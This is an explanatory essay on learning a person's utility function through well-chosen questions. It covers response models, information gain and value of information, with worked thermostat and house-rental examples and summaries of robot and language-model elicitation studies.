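# Learning one person's utility function from a few well-chosen questions, and deciding when to stop asking

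## What does it mean to learn a person's utility function by asking questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that a doctor, an adviser or a piece of software can choose well for them. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reviews its long history in decision analysis, marketing science and AI before turning to recommender systems that talk with their users.

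An active elicitation scheme uses each answer to revise its estimate of what the person wants, then uses that estimate to choose the next question, rather than following a fixed questionnaire. Eventually it has to stop and recommend something. Questions take time and patience, and people who face too many get tired and stop responding, so a scheme needs both good questions and a sensible stopping point.

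### The utility function, and how much of it to learn

A scheme estimates a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. For example, someone who likes a cool office might have to choose between thermostat settings of 21, 23 and 25 degrees. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, respectively, describe this person correctly because they are in the same order as the preferences. If only order mattered, 1, 0.1 and 0 would work just as well.

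The sizes of the numbers start to matter once chance comes in. A lottery $L$ yields outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, and its expected utility is

$$EU(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, u(x_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic 1944 result about such lotteries. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and has no circular preferences (transitivity). Suppose also that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to them (continuity), and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two they prefer (independence). Then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. It is unique except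 for its zero point and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

Setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 fixes the scale. A utility of 0.6 for 23 degrees then means that the person is indifferent between 23 degrees for sure and a lottery with a 60% chance of 21 and a 40% chance of 25. Someone whose utility for 23 degrees was 0.1 would take the lottery whenever the chance of 21 was above 10%.

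Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences. We can mostly elicit a utility function without settling this, because both camps accept that preferences are evidence about the function.

Learning a person's utility function can mean estimating the whole function or only finding the option it ranks highest. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) has the first aim. It assumes one true utility function and designs each question to shrink the set of functions that could still be it. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) has the second aim, and searches for the maximum of an unknown function using noisy comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi's *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) falls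 in between. It aims to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants, without needing to rank the rejected ones.

Finding the best option usually takes far fewer questions than learning the whole utility function. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a renter choosing among three houses. Each house has a score for rent, distance from the city centre and number of bedrooms, on scales where higher is better: (12.7, 5, 3), (13, 3, 2) and (10.5, 3, 2). The renter's utility is a weighted average of the three scores. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the first house wins with 9.99, against 9.8 and 8.05 for the others.

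A scheme could reach that recommendation from one rough fact about the weights. The third house is no better than the second on any criterion, so it drops out before the first question. The first house beats the second whenever rent carries less than about 77% of the total weight, however the renter divides the rest. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, makes the general point that a good decision rarely needs full knowledge of someone's preferences, because some outcomes can't happen in the situation at hand and some information would improve the decision too little to justify the effort of obtaining it.

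### Why not just ask for the numbers?

Asking people to state their utilities directly is difficult and unreliable, as *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) shows for decisions about prenatal testing. Each outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage, what the parents know and the chance of a later pregnancy. Even without the impossible and very unlikely combinations, more than 70 remained, and each would need its own number. People find such questions hard and need training before they start, and a significant share still give inconsistent answers. Different elicitation techniques also produce very different utilities for the same person. Many clinics had avoided these problems by using a single utility function for every patient, and so recommended the test to all women over 35, although the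 right choice depends heavily on how a particular woman feels about the risks.

The numbers people do give are easy to influence. *2534 Lecture 3* (Boutilier, 2014) describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate in a mock auction. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than those below.

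A more basic problem is that people may have no number to report. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use the example of tuning a car's suspension. A passenger can easily say which of two settings gives the better ride, but nobody can write a formula for ride comfort. Elicitation schemes therefore collect judgements that people can make and infer the numbers from them.

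### Four kinds of question

A preference query is a single question about what a person prefers. The most common kind is the pairwise comparison, such as "Would you rather have 21 degrees or 25?" In other kinds, the person picks a favourite from a longer list or ranks the options.

The most familiar alternative is a rating, such as "How good is 23 degrees, from 1 to 10?" or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings are quick, but they have several known defects. Scales differ from person to person, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out, and one person's scale can drift over time or stay anchored to the first few things they saw. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) adds that ratings can saturate. If all the good items get top marks, the ratings can't separate them.

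Most of the evidence favours comparisons over ratings when the fine order matters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds mathematically that ratings on a discrete scale with unknown personal thresholds need considerably more data than comparisons to produce a fine ranking, even if nobody makes a mistake. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge paintings both ways, and pairwise judgements did better than direct scores on all four aggregate measures.

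I wouldn't read this as a case for dropping ratings, and neither do the people who study the two together.

Goldberger and Rudi argue that comparing most pairs in a large pool would waste a question at the start, because the two items might turn out to be the worst ones. A few easy ratings can roughly show which items are good, and comparisons can then rank the best ones. Fageot and colleagues found in simulations that combining ratings and comparisons beat using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the scheme concentrated its comparisons on those items.

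Comparisons have weaknesses too, because they require a person to keep two things in mind at once and their wording can sway the answer. In an experiment that Boutilier also describes, 72% of people preferred a vaccination programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the certain option was reworded as "400 people will die", 78% preferred the gamble.

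A truthful comparison between two sure things also reveals only their order, so no number of such answers could distinguish the person with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 from the one with 1, 0.1 and 0. The standard gamble can, because it offers a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery: "Would you rather have 23 degrees for certain, or a 50% chance of 21 and a 50% chance of 25?" The first person takes the 23 degrees and the second takes the lottery. In a medical example from Chajewska and colleagues, a patient with a limiting health condition is asked whether they would take a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death.

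The classical standard gamble is used to find the exact probability at which the person is indifferent, which requires more precision than most people have. A yes-or-no question at one fixed probability is easier to answer, but the answer only gives an upper or lower bound on the utility.

The directional answer suits cases where the person experiences one option at a time. Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, wanted to find the temperature that an office worker likes best. They decided against asking for comparisons because, in their pilot studies, the room took about half an hour to settle at a new temperature, and by then people had probably forgotten the old one. Instead, they asked how satisfied the person was with the current conditions, and the person could answer "prefer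 warmer", "prefer cooler" or "satisfied". They took "prefer warmer" to mean that the utility function is rising at the current temperature, "prefer cooler" that it is falling, and "satisfied" that it is flat.

### How answers depend on utilities

To learn from an answer, a scheme needs a response model, which is the assumed probability of each answer given the person's utility function. The simplest assumption is that people always pick the option with the higher utility. Each answer then rules out every utility function that disagrees with it. This is efficient, but one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true function.

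Escamocher and colleagues assume that the person answers any question wrongly with a fixed probability $\rho$, say 0.1. This is convenient, but it makes errors as likely on an obvious choice as on a close one. Chajewska and colleagues note that answers to standard gambles are most reliable far from the point of indifference and least reliable near it.

The two standard formulas capture this pattern. In the probit model, the person's impression of each option is its true utility plus some random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and they choose whichever option seems better at that moment. The difference between two independent noise terms has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, so the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

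$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the person who likes a cool office has to choose between 21 and 23 degrees, a utility difference of 0.4. With $\tau = 0.1$ they pick 21 about 98% of the time, but with $\tau = 1$ they do so only about 60% of the time. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the most widely used choice model that allows for error. According to Cercola and colleagues, Bradley-Terry is the usual model for training language models on human preferences, while the probit version is standard in preferential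 Bayesian optimization, the search for a person's favourite option using comparisons.

Both formulas depend only on the utility difference divided by the noise, so doubling the utilities and the noise together changes neither result. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) can therefore fix the noise at one and let the scale of the utility function vary instead. This dependence also makes errors informative. If someone picks 21 over 23 nearly every time but wavers between 23 and 25, the first utility gap is probably larger, which perfectly consistent answers would not have revealed.

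Other kinds of answer need small changes to the formulas. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose position the model also learns. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds a third answer, indifference, for options that feel too close to tell apart.

For directional answers, Awalgaonkar and colleagues apply the probit curve to the slope. They code "warmer" as $y = +1$ and "cooler" as $y = -1$, and make the likelihood of an answer at temperature $x$ proportional to $\Phi(y\,u'(x))$, so a steep slope makes the right answer very likely. They code "satisfied" as 0. Since $\Phi(0)$ is one half at any slope, "satisfied" has no influence on the estimate under the formula as printed, even though it is presumably a strong hint that the person is near their favourite temperature.

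### From one answer to the next question

Before the first question, a scheme gives each possible utility function a probability. These probabilities are the prior. They can come from records of other people's preferences, as in Chajewska and colleagues' medical work, or from general knowledge, such as Awalgaonkar and colleagues' assumption that everyone has a single favourite temperature and likes a room less the further it is from that. After the person gives answer $r$ to query $q$, Bayes' rule turns the prior $P(u)$ into the posterior:

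$$P(u \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid q, u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(r \mid q, u')\,P(u')}.$$

The first factor in the numerator is the response model. Each answer raises the probability of the utility functions that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. If the range of functions is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

One answer can change the estimated utility of options that weren't in the question. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of someone who prefers A to B and C to D, and then says they prefer B to C. The last answer raises the estimate for B and lowers the estimate for C. The estimate for A also rises, because the person prefers A to B, and the estimate for D falls, because they prefer C to D.

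The whole procedure is a loop, which Chajewska and colleagues lay out in essentially this form:

1. Find the estimated optimum, the option with the highest expected utility under the current probabilities.
2. Check the stopping rule. If it holds, recommend the estimated optimum and finish.
3. Otherwise, score the possible queries with an acquisition function, which may reward information or better decisions, and ask the one with the highest score.
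4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule and go back to step 1.

When the questions end, *qEUBO* (2023) likewise recommends the option with the highest expected utility given the answers. The reason for stopping varies more. The answers may have proved one option best, the likely loss may have become small, or the person may want to stop.

### An example with three types of people

For example, an office thermostat has three settings, 21, 23 and 25 degrees, and its next user is equally likely to be any of three types. We can ask the user to compare any two settings. The user answers truthfully, and chooses at random when indifferent.

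| Type | Utility of 21° | Utility of 23° | Utility of 25° | Prior | Posterior after "21" to "21 or 25?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Warm | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Before any questions, the expected utility of 23 degrees is $(0.6 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.733$. For 21 it is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$, and by symmetry 25 has the same value. So 23 is the best first guess, although only one of the three types likes it best.

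The expected loss from stopping there is the average, over the current probabilities, of the utility the person loses by getting the recommended option instead of their true best. At 23 degrees, the cool and warm types each get 0.6 instead of 1 and the middle type loses nothing, so the expected loss is $(0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.267$. Utility has no natural unit, so treating a loss of 0.4 as equally bad for the cool and warm types is an assumption.

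Now suppose the question is "21 or 25?" and the user answers "21". A cool person would give this answer with probability 1, a middle person with probability 1/2 (they like both equally, so they choose at random) and a warm person with probability 0. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Dividing these by their total of 1/2 gives posterior probabilities of 2/3 for cool, 1/3 for middle and 0 for warm.

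The expected utility of 23 degrees is still 0.733, but that of 21 has risen to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.833$, so 21 becomes the estimated optimum. The expected loss falls to 0.167, all of it from the one-in-three chance that the user is a middle type whose coin toss moved the recommendation away from their favourite temperature.

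## How can a scheme pick the question that tells it most about the person?

The thermostat example started with "21 or 25?", but "21 or 23?" would have revealed more about the user. The acquisition functions in this section all score a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the utility function. They differ mostly in how they account for people who aren't sure what to answer.

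### Cutting down the set of possible weights

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and their utility is a weighted sum of an option's scores, like that of the renter choosing among three houses. The renter's three weights add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third, and we can draw every possible renter as a point in a triangle. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $a$ and $b$ are the scores of two houses, the renter prefers house $a$ exactly when

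$$w \cdot (a - b) > 0.$$

The weights that make the two houses equally good lie on a line through the triangle (or a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, if there are more weights). The answer shows which side of the line the renter's weights are on, and the scheme discards the other side.

How much the scheme learns depends on where the line falls. A choice between the renter's first two houses cuts off only a corner with 3% of the triangle's area, so if all weights start out equally likely, the scheme can already predict the answer with 97% certainty. (The question might still be worth asking to choose between those houses, which is what value of information measures.) A line through the middle rules out about half of the possible weights whatever the renter answers.

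The polyhedral method that Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004 finds a central point of the remaining region and fits an ellipsoid around the region. It then searches for two products whose dividing plane passes through the central point and is roughly perpendicular to the ellipsoid's longest axis. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* points out that successive planes can still be nearly parallel. In one test that began with a long, thin region, the first four cuts were nearly parallel and left the range of one of the two unknowns unchanged.

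The coordinate-wise method avoids this by choosing the planes first and then working out which products would produce them. With $d$ free weights (two for the renter), each round has three steps:

1. Find the smallest ball that contains every weight vector still possible.
2. Choose $d$ planes through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another.
3. For each plane, construct two options that would be equally good for anyone on the plane, ask the person to choose, and discard the side that disagrees with the answer.

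A full round multiplies the ball's radius by at most $\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$. If the starting radius is $r_0$, then after $k$ rounds every remaining weight vector lies within

$$2r_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)^{k/2}$$

of the true one. For the renter, every two questions reduce the radius by at least 29%. With ten free weights, a round takes ten questions and the guaranteed reduction is only 5%.

The paper works through a case with three attributes and true weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first question offers one option with scores of 0, 0.7 and 0.08 and another with 0.7, 0 and 0. The simulated person prefers the first, with a utility of 0.374 against 0.14, and this removes 45% of the triangle. The second question removes only about 9% of what is left, because the centre of the ball lies on the triangle's edge and the cut through it removes only a corner. The radius still falls from 0.71 to 0.45,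 which is better than the guaranteed 0.5. The guarantee is therefore about the region's longest dimension, and an individual question can still remove very little of the region's area.

In practice the method does much better than its worst case. It was tested on 100 simulated customers for a wireless headset, with unknown weights on price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. After two questions, the centre of the ball had the right sign for all four weights, for every customer. After about ten questions, every weight vector that was still possible also had the right signs, although the theory guaranteed this only after 39. The 2004 method was generally somewhat worse, and its results varied more from customer to customer.

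The same kind of cut works for some curved utility functions, if we approximate the curve with straight pieces and treat the rise along each piece as an unknown weight. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends this to people who also misjudge probabilities, as cumulative prospect theory describes. The utilities and the distorted probabilities then multiply each other, so an ordinary question no longer gives a flat cut. The paper introduces four types of question that still give one.

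All of these cuts rely on error-free answers, but good cuts make errors more likely, because people make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly tied. A good cut passes through the middle of the remaining region, which also contains the true weights. As that region shrinks, the two options get closer to a tie for this person, unless the scheme can make the options more different.

### Why an unpredictable answer isn't enough

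Volume removal adapts the idea of cutting to people who make mistakes. Just before the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the utility functions add up to $P(r \mid q)$, the chance the scheme had given to answer $r$ to question $q$, instead of 1. The answer has therefore removed $1 - P(r \mid q)$, and the score is the average of this over the possible answers:

$$V(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,\bigl(1 - P(r \mid q)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_r P(r \mid q)^2.$$

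With two possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question offering two identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score. The response model gives each option a probability of one half, which maximizes the score, but the answer reveals nothing about the person. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck at a different, more useful one.

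Options that aren't identical can still be too close for anyone to tell apart. In one of their examples, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Under volume removal, the robot would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second because this divides the range in half, but few people could give a meaningful answer.

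An answer may be hard to predict because the person's preferences are still unknown, or because the person has no clear preference between the two options. Volume removal scores both kinds of question equally, but only the first kind is useful.

### Information gain subtracts the noise

Information gain separates the two. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: if the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the utility function,

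$$IG(q) = H(u) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, H(u \mid r, q).$$

This version requires a full posterior for every possible answer. To get an easier one, we can write out the entropies and replace the posterior using Bayes' rule:

$$IG(q) = \sum_u \sum_r P(u)\,P(r \mid q, u)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid q, u)}{P(r \mid q)}.$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so this splits into

$$IG(q) = H(r \mid q) - \sum_u P(u)\, H(r \mid q, u).$$

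Here $H(r \mid q)$ is the entropy of the predicted answer, a measure of how uncertain that answer is. The sum is the noise term, which is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the person's utility function were known exactly.

The noise term penalises hard questions. If the two options are identical, the predicted answer and the noise each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the possible people would certainly choose one option and the other half would certainly choose the other, the predicted answer still has an entropy of 1 bit, but there is no noise. The gain is then 1 bit, the most that any question with two answers can provide.

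Between these extremes, the noise depends on the response model. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, with a utility gap of 0.4, the noise is 0.13 bits at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.97 bits at $\tau = 1$.

The three equally likely types of thermostat user show how this changes the choice of question. If users answer truthfully, only the cool type answers "21" to "21 or 23?", so that answer has probability 1/3. No type is indifferent, so there is no noise and the gain equals the entropy of the answer, 0.918 bits. For "21 or 25?", each answer has probability 1/2, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. But the middle type picks either answer with equal probability, which adds 1/3 bit of noise and reduces the gain to 0.667 bits.

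| Question | How users answer | Entropy of predicted answer | Noise term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 or 23?" | Truthfully | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| "21 or 25?" | Truthfully | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| "21 or 23?" | Bradley-Terry, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.131 |
| "21 or 25?" | Bradley-Terry, $\tau = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.685 | 0.315 |

Volume removal picks the worse question for truthful users, with a score of 0.5 for "21 or 25?" and 0.444 for "21 or 23?".

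The better question also depends on how reliable the user is, as the bottom half of the table shows. If users make frequent mistakes, "21 or 25?" gains more than twice as much as "21 or 23?". For the cool and warm types, the utilities of 21 and 25 differ by 1, so even a careless user of either type usually gives the right answer. The utilities of 21 and 23 differ by only 0.4 to 0.6, so mistakes hide most of the information in the answer. A scheme that assumes the wrong amount of noise can therefore ask the wrong question, and Bıyık and colleagues name the accuracy of the response model as the main limitation of their approach.

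### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in simulations and with people. Their robots showed the user two movements and asked which was better. From the answers they learned a reward function, the usual name in robotics for a utility function over the robot's movements. The simulated tasks were an abstract control problem, driving near another car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching around obstacles with a robot arm. With 100 randomly generated users, the robots learned the weights faster in all four tasks when they chose questions by information gain.

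Its simulated users also gave far fewer wrong answers than those given volume removal's questions, but only slightly fewer than those given random questions. I take this to mean that its questions were easier largely because they avoided the near-ties that volume removal tends to pick.

The study with people had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which method had produced which question. After each question, participants rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). Volume removal also produced more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulations.

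At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched one movement per method, optimised for the weights it had learned. In both tasks, they preferred the movement from information gain ($p < 0.05$). This is the more important result, because very easy questions could still reveal little. But the samples were small, and participants began by ranking the features of the movements to help them answer consistently, which ordinary users wouldn't do. The study also had no group that answered random questions, so it can't show how much people gain from careful selection.

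The 2019 paper also derived a condition for when to stop asking, based on the burden of each question, and claimed that picking the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdrew the claim about sequences in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The standard guarantee for choosing one question at a time doesn't carry over to information gain when each question depends on the earlier answers. Most schemes still choose this way because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general.

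In the later paper, people could also show the robot what they wanted before it asked anything. The paper proves that, under its model, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but a scheme that has already seen one can choose more informative questions.

### Questions written by a language model

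In these robot studies, the scheme chose from a fixed pool of movements and only had to learn a few weights. Language models can write a question about almost anything, so researchers have tried to use information gain to choose among the models' questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes five such attempts from 2023 to 2025. All five assumed that a person with known tastes would give a predictable answer. This assumption removes the noise term and brings back much the same flaw as in volume removal.

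In one of their examples, a scheme for recommending films could ask about the person's favourite ice cream. Favourite flavours vary a lot from person to person, so the answer is hard to predict. It would be just as hard to predict if the person's taste in films were already known, so the noise term reduces the question's score to zero. The noise term thus filters out irrelevant questions as well as difficult ones.

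BED-LLM keeps the noise term and estimates everything with the language model. To guess what the person wants, the model writes a varied list of hypotheses in ordinary language, such as names in a guessing game or short paragraphs describing someone's taste in films. It then drops any hypothesis that would have made one of the earlier answers too unlikely (below 20% in the experiments). It treats the remaining hypotheses as equally probable.

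Next, the model writes a set of candidate questions, 15 for the guessing game and 8 for films. For each question and each hypothesis $\theta_n$, it estimates the probability of every permitted answer. With $N$ hypotheses, averaging these probabilities gives the predicted answer

$$\hat{P}(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(r \mid q, \theta_n),$$

and the estimated information gain is the entropy of this average minus the average of the separate entropies. The scheme asks the question with the highest estimate.

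In an example with famous people, the question "Is this person European?" has a predicted entropy of 0.97 bits and a noise term of 0.17, for a gain of 0.80. The question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a predicted entropy of 0.89 bits, but the gain is only 0.01 because nearly all of that entropy is noise, since even someone who knew the person's name couldn't answer.

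The questions and hypotheses are free text, but the person has to answer from a short list, such as yes or no, or five options that include "none of the above". This limits what the person can say, but it keeps the entropies meaningful. The same reply or taste can be worded in many ways, so a language model's uncertainty about the exact words is a poor measure of its uncertainty about the person.

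This is also why BED-LLM calculates information gain from the entropy of the answers rather than the entropy of the hypotheses. The two calculations give the same result for a proper probability model, but a language model's estimates may not be consistent with each other. A variant that used the entropy of the hypotheses did worse in the guessing game with every model. In one timed run, it also took about 41 hours, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM.

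The guessing game was 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. One copy of a language model asked the questions and, in the main comparison, another copy of the same model answered them. GPT-4o's success rates show how much each part of the method contributes:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asked to write a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
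| Asked to reason first, then write one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Information gain, without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Predicted entropy only, without the noise term | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Checking the hypotheses makes the biggest difference. Without the check, language models suggest answers that contradict what they have been told. GPT-4o-mini, for example, suggested Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. The noise term also helps. BED-LLM beat the version without it in all 18 combinations of six models and three categories, though the five-point difference for animals could be chance. BED-LLM is slower than a plain prompt. One model took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games with BED-LLM, compared with 26 minutes when it simply wrote its own questions.

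A second experiment is closer to real preference elicitation. One language model turned the ratings of 200 real film viewers into written profiles, and another played each viewer. After up to five multiple-choice questions, the scheme recommended ten films, and the model playing the viewer scored them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, most clearly when the model asking and the model answering came from different families. The version without the noise term did no better than simple prompting.

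The advantage was smaller than in the guessing game, and there are reasons for caution. All six models date from 2024, so a current model might need less help to ask a good question. No real person answered questions in either experiment. A model given a written profile can always give a definite preference, but a real viewer may not know whether they prefer slow dramas to clever thrillers until they have watched a few.

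## How can a scheme pick the question that most improves its decision?

Vendrov and colleagues point out that information gain also rewards learning things about a person that don't matter to the decision. Other acquisition functions therefore score a question by how much its answer should improve the final choice.

### Value of information

The value of information is the expected rise in the utility of the final decision from asking one more question. For a question $q$ with possible answers $r$, it is

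$$VOI(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,\max_x E[u(x) \mid r, q] \;-\; \max_x E[u(x)].$$

To compute the first term, the scheme takes each possible answer in turn, updates its probabilities as if the person had given that answer, and finds the option $x$ with the highest expected utility. It then averages these highest expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of its answer. The second term is the expected utility of the option that is best now. Before subtracting the cost of asking, the value can't be negative, because the scheme could always ignore the answer. It is zero if the same option stays best whatever the person says.

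In the thermostat example, the best first guess is 23 degrees, with an expected utility of 0.733. Suppose the user answers "21 or 23?" truthfully. One user in three says "21", which identifies them as the cool type, so they get their favourite setting, with a utility of 1. The others are equally likely to be middle or warm, and 23 degrees is still the best choice for them, with an expected utility of $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$. The average is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.867$, so the question is worth $0.867 - 0.733 = 0.133$. After "21 or 25?", the best option has an expected utility of 0.833 whichever answer the user gives, so that question is worth 0.100.

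Information gain also ranked "21 or 23?" first, but the two scores can rank questions very differently. Suppose a host must order one dish for a guest from pizza, curry, liver and tripe. The guest's favourite is pizza with 80% probability and curry with 20%. The favourite has a utility of 1, and the other of the two has 0.5. The guest dislikes both liver and tripe. One has a utility of 0.1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one, whichever of pizza and curry the guest prefers.

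If the guest answers truthfully, "liver or tripe?" provides the maximum of 1 bit of information, but it is worthless because the host will order pizza either way. "Pizza or curry?" provides only 0.72 bits, but it raises the guest's expected utility from 0.9 to 1, so it is worth 0.1.

The renter choosing among three houses is a less artificial case. A question about two imaginary houses could cut the triangle of possible weights in half and provide 1 bit. But the first house would still be best on average in both halves, so the answer couldn't change the recommendation. Asking the renter to choose between the first two real houses provides only about 0.2 bits, but it is the only comparison of real houses with any value. That value is small, about 0.003 on a scale where the first house averages 6.9, because the renter would prefer the second house to the first in only 3% of cases, and usually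 by very little.

### When one answer isn't enough

Unreliable answers reduce a question's value, sometimes to zero. The table compares both scores for the thermostat user, whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Question | How users answer | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21 or 23?" | Truthfully | 0.918 | 0.133 |
| "21 or 25?" | Truthfully | 0.667 | 0.100 |
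| "21 or 23?" | $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.131 | 0.001 |
| "21 or 25?" | $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.315 | 0.021 |
| "21 or 23?" | $\tau = 1$ | 0.035 | 0 |
| "21 or 25?" | $\tau = 1$ | 0.107 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the user makes so many mistakes that no single answer could move the recommendation away from 23 degrees, so the scheme would have no reason to ask anything. However, if it asked "21 or 25?" twice and the user said "21" both times, 21 degrees would become the best choice. If the mistakes are independent, the pair of questions is worth about 0.030, although each question alone is worth nothing. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts how much an answer is expected to change the scheme's beliefs about the user, even when the recommendation would stay the same.

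The formula looks only one question ahead, which can slow later progress even when single answers do have value. Vendrov and colleagues ran simulations with 1,682 films and measured how much utility the person lost by not getting their true favourite. A scheme that always asked the question with the highest value of information reduced this loss fastest over the first two questions, but it needed six questions in total to bring the loss down to about a tenth of its starting level. A much cruder rule needed five. It picked two plausible users at random from the current probabilities and asked the person to choose between those users' favourite films. One question is a small difference, but the cruder rule also requires very little computation.

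### Searching a large catalogue

Finding the question with the highest value of information is slow when there are many options. A catalogue of 1,682 films has about 1.4 million pairs to compare, and for each pair the scheme must find the best film after each possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues found that an exhaustive search took more than a day, while their own method took under three seconds. Their method treats the films' attributes as continuous numbers, improves an imaginary pair by gradient ascent, and then replaces the imaginary films with real ones.

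An older shortcut, which Viappiani and Boutilier published in 2010, starts with any pair of options. The scheme works out which option it would recommend after each answer, makes those two options the new question, and repeats until the question stops changing. If people answer truthfully, no step can lower the value of the question. But the procedure may stop too early. If it starts from "21 or 25?" in the thermostat example, it would recommend 21 after "21" and 25 after "25", so it never reaches the better question. Running it from several starting pairs reduces this risk.

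Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, found a way to avoid imagining the answers at all. Their score is the expected utility of the better of the two options in the question,

$$EUBO(a, b) = E[\max\{u(a), u(b)\}].$$

They proved that if people make no mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. After asking about a pair, a scheme could recommend whichever option the person picked, which would be the better of the two, so the question leads to an expected utility of at least $EUBO(a, b)$. For any question, the scheme has one option it would recommend after each answer. The EUBO of those two options is at least the expected utility that the question leads to, so no question can beat the pair with the highest EUBO.

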